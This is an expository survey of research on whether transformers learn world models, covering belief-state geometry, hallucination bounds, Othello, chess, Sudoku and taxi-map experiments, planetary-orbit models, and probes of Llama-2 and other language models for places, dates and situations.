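In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from processes with known hidden states. One process had three hidden states, and the possible posteriors over them form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from 64 of the network's activations reproduced the fractal, even when fitted on only 20 percent of the inputs. The fractal disappeared when the researchers shuffled which posterior belonged to which input.

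They also used a process with 36 possible posteriors, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the posteriors ($R^2 = 0.95$), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network was therefore keeping information that is useful only for predicting later tokens. No single layer contained the whole posterior, but all the layers together did.

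These processes had at most five hidden states and three kinds of token. Shai and colleagues expect natural language to have more hidden states than a network has dimensions, so a language model would have to compress them. They did not test whether the network uses these representations to carry out Bayesian updates. Good prediction also doesn't require a linear representation, since a hand-built transformer solves the 36-posterior task without one.

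Text alone also cannot identify the hidden process that generated it, because infinitely many hidden processes can generate exactly the same sequences. An optimal predictor only has to separate pasts that lead to different futures. Tracking the weather helps predict the diary if the diarist looks out of the window, but if the diarist copies a newspaper's forecast, it is enough to track the newspaper. Similarly, tracking facts helps predict ordinary text only if they explain something in it that the writers' beliefs do not.

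### Facts that appear once or never

The theorems about entailment and hidden states assume perfect probabilities, but real training text is finite and leaves many facts out. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated language model trained on such text will invent some facts. Kalai and colleagues later extended this to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know".

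They assume that the training text contains no errors and that the facts are arbitrary, so that nobody could infer one from the others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year in which *The Shining* came out. Each question has one correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of the possible answers. With $N$ training examples, a model's error rate satisfies, with probability at least 99 percent,

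$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by $N$. $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

Suppose the text has 100 million records of birthdays, and 20 percent of them concern someone who appears in no other record. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, and we can set $\delta$ at 0.01. The bound is then

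$$0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - 0.01 \approx 0.17,$$

so the model names a wrong date at least 17 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model would keep its errors to about 20 percent, so the bound is fairly tight. With only 10,000 records, the term with the square root would be 0.90 and the bound would be useless.

The singleton rate matters because of an estimator that Alan Turing devised, in which the share of a sample made up of items that appear once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the records concern people mentioned once, about a fifth of future questions will concern people the text never mentioned. A calibrated model will answer those questions about as often as the writers would, and its guesses at their birthdays will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The unavoidable errors come mostly from these unseen birthdays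 rather than from birthdays the model has seen once, which it may well memorise.

The argument gives no reason to expect errors on facts that follow a rule, as in arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala also note that most books and articles appear in many places, so invented references probably have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity. For true-or-false questions, $|E| = 1$ and the bound falls below zero, though Kalai and colleagues have separate results for questions with few answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the original bound becomes vacuous if the corpus is too large relative to the number of possible statements missing from it.

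A model can also avoid these errors by giving up calibration, for example by replying "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) reduced invented facts by making a model put too much probability on facts it had learned well.

The theorem applies to systems that generate answers, and it need not apply to a system that only states probabilities. Take 1,000 people whose birthdays the text never mentions. There are 365,000 possible statements like "this person was born on that day", and a sensible model gives each one a probability of 1/365. Exactly 1,000 of them are true, or one in 365, so the model is perfectly calibrated, and its probabilities for each person sum to one. But if the same model has to name a date for each person, about 997 of its answers will be false.

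The bound is therefore no obstacle to a design like Scientist AI's Predictor. A system that must give answers can do so only when its confidence is above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models the scoring rule in advance, such as one point for a correct answer, minus nine for a wrong one and zero for "I don't know". Answering then raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 percent confident.

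### What the theorems require of writers

To recover entailment from text, we need people's writing to depend on their beliefs in a way that we know or can learn from labelled examples. The meanings of their words must also be stable enough to determine from a finite number of examples. A fact can enter an optimal predictor's hidden state only if it affects what people write, and if the fact is arbitrary, someone must have written it down.

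Neither the entailment theorem nor the one about hidden states requires the writers to be right. In the entailment theorem, the state $w$ is what the writer believes. If everyone sincerely believed that people use at most ten percent of their brains, the test would still correctly show that this claim entails using less than half. An optimal predictor would also keep track of its writers' belief in the claim. Finding out whether such beliefs are true still takes evidence that does not depend on them, such as measurements.

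## Experiments in small worlds whose true state is known

Researchers train transformers on sequences from board games, street maps and planetary orbits to find out what real networks learn, which theorems about ideal predictors cannot show. The training data never includes the board or the map, but the researchers know the true state at every step and can compare it with what the network has learned.

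### A board the network never saw

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this purpose, but the best-known experiment uses Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player encloses a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the enclosed discs are turned over to that player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of games. A transcript lists only the squares in order of play, not which discs were turned over. The network had one token for each of the 60 playable squares and no information about which squares are neighbours.

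One copy of the network learned from a set of about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The championship copy's top prediction was illegal 5.17 percent of the time and the other copy's only 0.01 percent, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so memorization can't explain the low error rates.

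They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The lowest error rates in any layer were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A nonlinear probe can do some of the computing itself, but on the untrained network it did little better than a linear one, so most of the improvement must come from what the network had learned.

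To test whether the network used this board, the researchers changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square, then ran the rest of the network. They compared the edited board's legal moves with the same number of the network's most probable moves. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edit worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59), which could not have appeared in the training data. This is the study's strongest evidence because it shows that the represented board helps determine the predicted moves.

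The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable, a disc's colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is Black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the opponent is Black. No weighted sum of "whose disc" and "whose turn" can express this, so a linear probe for colour fails even though the network has the information.

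Adding a single vector at each layer was then enough to edit the board, with 0.10 errors. But in the second half of the game, the network often computed the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it had probably learned shortcuts as well. Editing the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use the shortcuts alongside the board. The basic finding also holds for other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports recovering the board from seven language models trained on the game, without supervision and with up to 99 percent accuracy.

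Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended the method to chess games played by people. The network learned to represent the board and to estimate the players' skill, which the transcripts don't mention. Estimating skill helps predict moves because weak and strong players move differently from the same position. Karvonen could change the network's representations of both the board and skill, and adding a skill vector to its activations raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times.

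### Representations with an unexpected form

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 97.5 percent of new ones. Linear probes for the contents of each cell, which is how a person would describe the grid, reached only about 80 percent accuracy. Probes for whether a digit appears anywhere in a given row, column or three-by-three box were perfect in the middle layers. The rules depend on this information, since a 7 can go in an empty cell only if its row, column and box contain no 7. When the researchers edited the activations to indicate that the row, column and box already contained the digit the network was about to place, its top choice changed in 99 percent of cases.

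As in Othello, probing for the most obvious variable would have led researchers to underestimate the network. Researchers who look for truth in a language model run the same risk, and they have no rulebook to help them choose better variables.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes an even simpler world. A walker takes twenty random steps on a grid but must finish at a fixed endpoint. In transformers trained on the first few steps, the first attention layer roughly averages the moves so far, which gives the walker's position divided by the number of steps. After right, right, up and left, for example, the walker is at (1, 1) and the average is (0.25, 0.25). In one version, obstacles gave three positions identical probabilities for the next step but different probabilities for later steps. The transformers still represented the three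 positions differently, much as Shai and colleagues found for hidden states.

Recurrent networks trained on the same walks predicted equally well, and probes could recover the position from them too. But the position was mixed with other information instead of forming a separate stage. So networks that predict equally well can differ in how easily someone can extract the same world from them.

### Two histories, one state

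Vafa, Chen and colleagues argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. In one of their examples, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of states, because hardly any of them contain a full column.

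Their alternative builds on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations, while for two that lead to different states, at least one continuation, possibly a long one, must be legal after only one of them.

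For example, a tiny version of the game might have two columns, L and R, with room for two discs each. The state is the number of discs in each column. The histories LR and RL lead to the same state. The histories L and R lead to different states, but either column is a legal next move after both, so the difference appears only in longer continuations. The continuation LL is legal after R, but after L it would put a third disc in column L. LL, LRL and RLL are the only continuations that are legal after R but become illegal after L at the last move. Vafa and colleagues call such a set the boundary between two states.

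The distinction test measures how much of the boundary a model recognises. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above some threshold, usually 0.01. If $B$ is the boundary and $A(s)$ is the set of continuations the model accepts after history $s$, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (A(s_1) \setminus A(s_2))|}{|B|}.$$

A model that always gives L and R a probability of 0.5 accepts every continuation after every history, so its recall is 0 out of 3. The precision score is the share of the model's distinctions that are real.

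The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. The model scores 1 if it accepts the same continuations after both, and 0 if the researchers find a continuation that it accepts after only one history. The 50–50 model gets a perfect score because it treats all histories alike, so both tests are necessary. Another model might always make legal moves but accept only L after LR and only R after RL. It would score 100 percent on a count of legal moves but fail the compression test, because its predictions depend on the order of past moves even though both orders lead to the same state.

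### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi trips. Each sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model was trained on shortest paths, one on shortest paths on maps with randomly altered distances, and one on random walks. To test detours, they sometimes replaced a model's chosen direction with a random legal one and let the model continue.

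| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Altered distances | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new trips, but only 69 percent of its routes were valid when one turn in a hundred was a detour. The model trained on random walks handled detours much better, with 74 percent of its routes valid even when three quarters of its turns were random detours.

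The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, using a program that added a false street only when no real one would fit. The map contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have needed flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan.

Othello-GPT showed the same contrast between kinds of training data. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, and the model trained on championship games scored 0.00. When random moves were forced on them 10 percent of the time, the random-game model completed 97 percent of games legally and the championship model completed 5 percent.

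Imitation explains some of this. A driver who always takes the shortest path never turns into a street that leads away from the destination. A perfect predictor of such drivers would give that turn almost no probability, so the distinction test would count the street as missing from its map. The detour failures are harder to explain this way, because there the model's own routes became invalid. Still, recovering the map, rather than predicting taxi drivers, requires a model that can pass the distinction test and handle detours.

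The scores also depend on the probability threshold for accepting a turn. With a threshold of one in ten thousand, the random-walk model scores 0.79 for compression and 0.97 for distinction recall, which makes it look considerably more like a correct map. At one in a million, compression rises to 0.99 but recall falls to 0.11.

In a test closer to ordinary text, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, the models often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. GPT-4's compression score was only 0.21, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so we can infer little from the scores about current systems, but the test is still a good way to look for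 incoherent beliefs.

### The map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a far better map in the random-walk taxi model's activations than its routes suggested. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90 percent accuracy, that the taxi was there. They also edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position to an intersection next to its destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the correct final turn in more than half of the trials.

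Streets were somewhat harder to recover. When the researchers inserted the representation of an intersection and fed in a move, the representation of the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6 percent of streets, and was among the five that grew most for 93.3 percent. The model also represents the direction of the destination. Removing this representation left the model's turns legal but severely impaired its ability to reach distant destinations.

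The model can have a good map and still produce bad routes because of how it stores the map. It represents 4,516 intersections as directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation lies in only 244 of them, so the directions overlap. The average angle between an intersection's direction and the closest other direction is 48 degrees. The cosine of 48 degrees is about 0.67, so a signal for one intersection also registers for another at about two thirds of its strength. If the signal weakens and noise grows, the wrong intersection can register more strongly than the right one, and the model makes a turn that would be legal at the wrong intersection. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

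The signal weakens most when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination. Such situations are very rare in training but common in the tests. Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of histories from the compression test, and in all of them, including the 94 that failed, the activations indicated the correct intersection after both histories. Moving the destination further away without changing the histories lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score can therefore result from the difficulty of a long route rather than from an error in how the model tracks the taxi's position.

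This rebuts the claim that the random-walk model has no coherent map, but not the same claim about the other models. In the model trained on shortest paths, only 12.7 percent of intersections met the same standard of accuracy. Interference also explains only part of the random-walk model's failures, since strengthening the signal for the correct position raised its compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, well short of 1.

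### Ellipses and forces

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network could also get from the orbits to the force that explains them. A transformer trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions predicted new orbits almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999).

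The researchers then trained the network further on examples of the true forces. Its predicted forces were poor, though a few examples should have been enough if it already represented what Newton's theory needs. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. One law made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

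Vafa and colleagues use a method they call an inductive bias probe, which trains a network on many small invented tasks whose answers depend only on the true state. In Othello, they randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each board and checked whether the network gave the same answer for different histories that led to the same board. A transformer that had learned the game gave matching answers 70 percent of the time, no better than an untrained one (71 percent). The networks tended to group different boards that allowed the same next moves. Next-token training rewards that grouping, which is enough for playing legally.

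Part of the force test was impossible to pass. A planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so nobody could work out the full size of the force from the planet's positions. But the positions do show how the force changes with distance, and the network's formulas were also wrong about this.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the network's design in *From Kepler to Newton*. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together. It learned this too imprecisely to calculate distances well. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, added noise during training to stop errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could see.

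With a hundred past positions, the activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, this reversed, and the force reached 0.999. The reason is visible in the equation of motion. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a(r_t)\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $r_t$ is now the planet's position and $a$ its acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass. A network that sees only two positions has to compute $a$, whereas one that sees a hundred can simply continue the curve.

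The networks given longer inputs predicted more accurately, so lower loss favoured Kepler's description over Newton's. The researchers got Newton's only by restricting the input in a way that suits Newtonian physics. They also relied on linear probes, which do not show whether the network would apply the force correctly to a new task.

### Opponents that look for mistakes

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models on random games, human games and games played by chess engines. They then played against the models to provoke illegal moves. Their strongest attacker picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

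On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time. Yet the attacker forced an illegal move in 97 percent of games against a model trained on ten million random games. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in a little under 40 percent of games that started from openings in the training data, and in 86 percent of games that started with thirty random legal moves by each side. Some other models became unreliable as soon as a game ran longer than any in their training data, although the rules of chess do not depend on a game's length.

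Another attacker, which chose moves that would make a board probe misread the position, was much less effective. When it did provoke an illegal move from one of the models trained on large datasets, that move was usually also illegal on the board that the probe read from the activations. In those cases, the model made the move even though its activations contained enough information to rule it out. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards they extracted play no causal role in most of their models. However, their probes read only the last layer, where the network may already have finished using the board. The successful edits to Othello-GPT also changed earlier layers.

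### Why a probe can succeed where these tests fail

A probe's accuracy is an average over typical inputs, but a single error in a long continuation is enough to fail a test. If a network tracks its position correctly at 99 percent of steps, and its errors are independent, it has a $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$ chance of completing sixty steps without an error. Detours and attackers also push it into unusual states, where its accuracy may be much lower than average. Even a correct representation helps only if later layers use it instead of a shortcut that gives the same answer on most of the training data.

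Training data made the largest difference in the taxi and Othello experiments. Random walks and random games include states that efficient drivers and expert players avoid, and they show many different ways to continue from each state. More data also helped. A chess model trained on 500,000 random games made an illegal move in 95 percent of its games against an opponent who moved at random, compared with 67 percent for a model trained on ten million.

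A different training objective can help a little. Teoh, Tomar and Ahn (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that next-token prediction gives transformers no inherent incentive to compress a history into a compact, consistent state, so they also train the network to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues compared two taxi models of equal size. The one trained this way encoded 94.8 percent of the streets tested, against 81.9 percent for the one with ordinary training. Its compression score was only slightly higher, at 0.56 against 0.52.

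Human text is more like expert games than random ones, because people write about what they find useful or interesting and leave out most of what they take for granted. A network can predict such text well without representing the many dull facts that connect one topic to another. If the taxi results carry over, the network's beliefs may seem sound on familiar questions but prove unreliable on unusual ones.

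### True records from a single source

Every sequence in these experiments is a true record. The moves in an Othello transcript were all played, and the streets in a taxi route all exist. By contrast, a network may be able to predict ordinary text by tracking only what its writers believe.

A closer analogy would be a set of Othello games with written descriptions of the board after each move. Suppose some of the writers wrongly believe that players cannot capture discs diagonally. To predict every description, a network would need to represent the real board, the board these writers imagine, and which kind of writer is writing. Probes might find both boards, and editing either one might change the predicted text, so the editing test that worked for Othello-GPT would not show which board was real. Karvonen's chess model estimates players' skill, which is a step towards representing the people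 behind a record, but a weak player's moves still change the board, so the record contains no false accounts of it.

These worlds are also small, and their training data is plentiful. The random-walk taxi model learned from 4.7 billion tokens covering 4,580 intersections, or roughly a million tokens per intersection, whereas many facts in ordinary text appear only once.

Finally, the researchers relied on the true state to find the representations. Beckmann and colleagues, for example, used the taxi's known position as a label, and located an intersection in the taxi model by averaging the model's activations over the times the taxi was there. Nobody has such labels for disputed questions in history or politics. To find a representation of truth on those subjects, researchers have to use questions whose answers are known, and then show that the representation also works on questions whose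 answers are unknown.

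## Probing language models for places, dates and situations

Facts such as where Rome is and when Dante died are undisputed, so researchers can label thousands of places and people with the right answers and check whether a language model's activations contain them. These models learned from ordinary text by many writers rather than from flawless records of a single game or city.

### Coordinates and dates in Llama-2

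Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of open language models. They ran each name through the model on its own and recorded the activations at the name's last token. This gives a table $A$ with one row per name and one column per activation. The probe is a set of weights $W$ that turns each row into a predicted position or date, and ridge regression chooses the weights by

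$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2,$$

where $Y$ holds the true answers. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual names. The score on new names is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Names | Number | $R^2$, Llama-2-7B | $R^2$, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
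| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The larger model did better on every set. Nonlinear probes added little, so a weighted sum is enough to read the information out. Asking the model for the location made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes worse.

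Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could produce a map that isn't in the network. Suppose the activations contain only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could put a weight of 64 on the feature for Norway and 42 on the one for Italy, and it would predict a reasonable latitude for every town in both countries. The geography would come from the labels used to train the probe.

To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give an error of 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others but not in the right position. They call this weak evidence that the network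 has coordinates of its own, since a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result.

They also found single neurons whose activity tracks place or time. Fixing one such neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. They concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model" and conjectured that these ingredients support a fuller causal model.

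### How much is already in word associations

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated two of these analyses with static word embeddings instead of a language model. These embeddings give each word a vector that is computed from the words that occur near it and is the same in every sentence. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the averages. With three standard sets of vectors, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

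These vectors contain geographic information because people write differently about different places. The vectors for names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors for names of western places are closer to those for names of American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can estimate longitude by combining many such hints.

The language models still did much better. To find out why, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the true and predicted positions, then correlated what remained. A probe that picked up only a place's country would score zero on this test. For latitude, the correlation was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for the smaller model Pythia-2.8B and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the sets of static vectors. For historical figures, grouped by century instead of country, no representation scored above 0.12.

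The transformers' advantage therefore comes mostly from choosing the right country or century. Predicting each place's latitude from its country's average alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.96, higher than Llama-2-7B's 0.88. A high $R^2$ on a world map is thus weak evidence that a model can tell which of two Italian towns is further north.

In another analysis, which is more favourable to Llama-2, he removed from the model's activations everything a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. This probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what static vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore contains more local geography than the worldwide probe detected, and much of it is not in the static vectors.

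Averaged word vectors have a handicap, because they cannot distinguish two places or people with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. The comparison covers only names with such a vector:

| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
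| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors' $R^2$ matches Pythia's on places and comes close to Llama-2's on year of death. But Pythia's typical error on places is half that of the article vectors. $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can outweigh many good predictions. The article vectors also have two advantages, since the researcher supplies the identity of each place or person, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names.

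When a whole continent was left out of the probe's training data, every representation predicted the positions of places there less accurately than guessing the average. The earlier test left out single countries, so the probe could still learn from their neighbours. If the network had one direction for latitude and another for longitude across the whole globe, the probe should have worked on a new continent. The network could still have a map in some other form.

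Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for such a form. His method searches for whichever functions of time or place the activations predict best, instead of training a probe to predict the year or latitude itself. In Llama-2-7B, these functions could be arranged to pick out individual decades and many US states. This is consistent with a network that locates things by region and period, which is coarser than coordinates but more detailed than a list of countries.

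Modell also tested whether the model uses this information. For 1,400 songs, films and books, he added a vector for a chosen year to the activations at the end of the title, then had the model complete a sentence about the release date. This had some success in moving the model's answers towards the chosen year. Adding the vector worked best in the earlier half of the network and had no effect from layer 20 of 32 onwards. Static embeddings can't explain this result, since it concerns how the model uses the information. But the experiment covers only stated release dates. A model with a real timeline should also be able to use those dates to work out, for example, whether one author could have read another's book.

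Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding, even for new names, is not enough to tell a representation of the world from associations between words. He does not claim that language models lack world models. Llama-2's advantage might come from richer associations or from something different in kind, and his comparisons cannot fully separate the two. The largest model he probed has seven billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently. His baseline is partly encouraging for recovering a world model from text, because it shows that even crude statistics of the text contain a rough geography.

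### Situations that a passage describes

Associations between words help much less with a situation invented for a single passage. If someone pours the first beaker into the second and then drains the second, both end up empty. If they drain the second before pouring, it ends up full. The words are the same in both cases, so the average of their vectors is the same too.

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) probed two language models, BART and T5, for the state of the situation a passage describes. Alchemy passages list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to pour, mix or drain them. TextWorld passages come from text adventure games with keys, chests and doors. The researchers trained the models further to continue these passages, then froze the models and trained linear probes to recover the state at the end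 of each passage.

In Alchemy, the probe on T5 got 75.5 percent of individual beakers completely right, but it got every beaker in a passage right only 14.3 percent of the time. In TextWorld, it got 96.9 percent of objects or pairs of objects right, and 53.8 percent of whole states. Simply assuming that each beaker still held its original contents would have got 62.7 percent of beakers right, so the probe's gain was modest. The gain was larger for whole states, which that assumption never got right in Alchemy. T5 did nearly as well on single beakers without the extra training (74.1 percent), so most of this ability came from pre-training on ordinary text.

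Li and colleagues then edited the state. They took one passage that ends with the first beaker empty and another that ends with the second one empty. They copied the second passage's activations for the words describing the second beaker into the activations for the first passage. The resulting combination, which no real text had produced, should represent two empty beakers. T5's next instruction was consistent with both being empty 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two original passages.

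Later work has been less encouraging. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that tests based on models' predictions gave different results from the probes, which suggests that the models either do not capture the state or do not use it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined passages about objects in boxes and found that Llama-3.1-70B does not encode the contents of all the boxes in the activations of the final token. The model may instead keep each object's state near the words that name it, which is where Li and colleagues found the state of the beakers. Anyone extracting the whole situation would then have to assemble it from separate pieces, which might contradict each other.

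### Reading out who has which property

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, extended probing from single properties to complete statements. Their passages describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the method should return LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

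Finding the words is the easy part. One set of probes looks at each token and decides whether it represents a known name, country, occupation or food. The harder part is to match each property with its owner. The method relies on earlier evidence that activations split into two parts:

$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0), \qquad Z_{\text{Laos}} = f_A(\text{Laos}) + b_A(0).$$

The first part identifies the word. The second works like a tag linking things that belong together. Bob and Peru have a different pair of tags, $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$. To find the tags, Feng and colleagues erased the difference between them and measured which small changes to the activations restored the right answer to questions such as "Which country does Alice live in?". They needed only 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions, and swapping two people's activations in these dimensions made the model swap their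 countries in its answers. The method reads out statements by assigning each property to the person whose tag fits it best.

They trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. They compared the results with the answers the model gave when asked directly. The score is the number of statements that appear in both the correct list and the extracted list, divided by the number that appear in either. If each list has six statements and they share five, the score is $5/7$, or about 0.71.

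| Passages | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, with the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, after training to answer them wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The last three rows show cases where the model's stated answers and the probes disagreed. The instruction "Always answer the opposite" ruined the answers but barely affected the probes. In the last row, the researchers had trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages. Its answers were always wrong, but the probes still recovered most of the statements.

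A model that has to avoid the right answer may need to work it out first, which makes these results less surprising. A third test involved no deliberate falsehood. The passages gave two people's genders and occupations, sometimes against stereotype, and the researchers compared the model's answers with the probes' output. Both were less accurate when the passage went against the stereotype, though the probes were significantly less biased. Feng and colleagues infer that bias affects how the model represents the situation as well as how it answers. Of the three tests, this one is closest to an imitated misconception, because the error comes from a learned association, and it partly affected the probes too.

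The method has so far worked only in a small closed world, where each kind of property had between 14 and 60 possible values. With three people, the measure of similarity between tags did not clearly separate the second from the third. The method also recovers what a passage says, whether or not it is true. This could help with contextualization, where software must identify what a document claims, but deciding whether to believe the claim is a separate problem.

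### What a successful probe leaves open

A linear probe on a large network has thousands of adjustable weights, so it may find patterns that have little to do with what the network learned. Control tasks test for this by training the probe on labels with the same structure but no meaningful connection to the activations. In one control, Li and colleagues tried to read the state of one beaker from the words describing another, and the probe did barely better than guessing the most common state. In TextWorld, reading an object's state from mentions of a different object lowered the probe's score by only a few percentage points, so the information there is spread across the passage.

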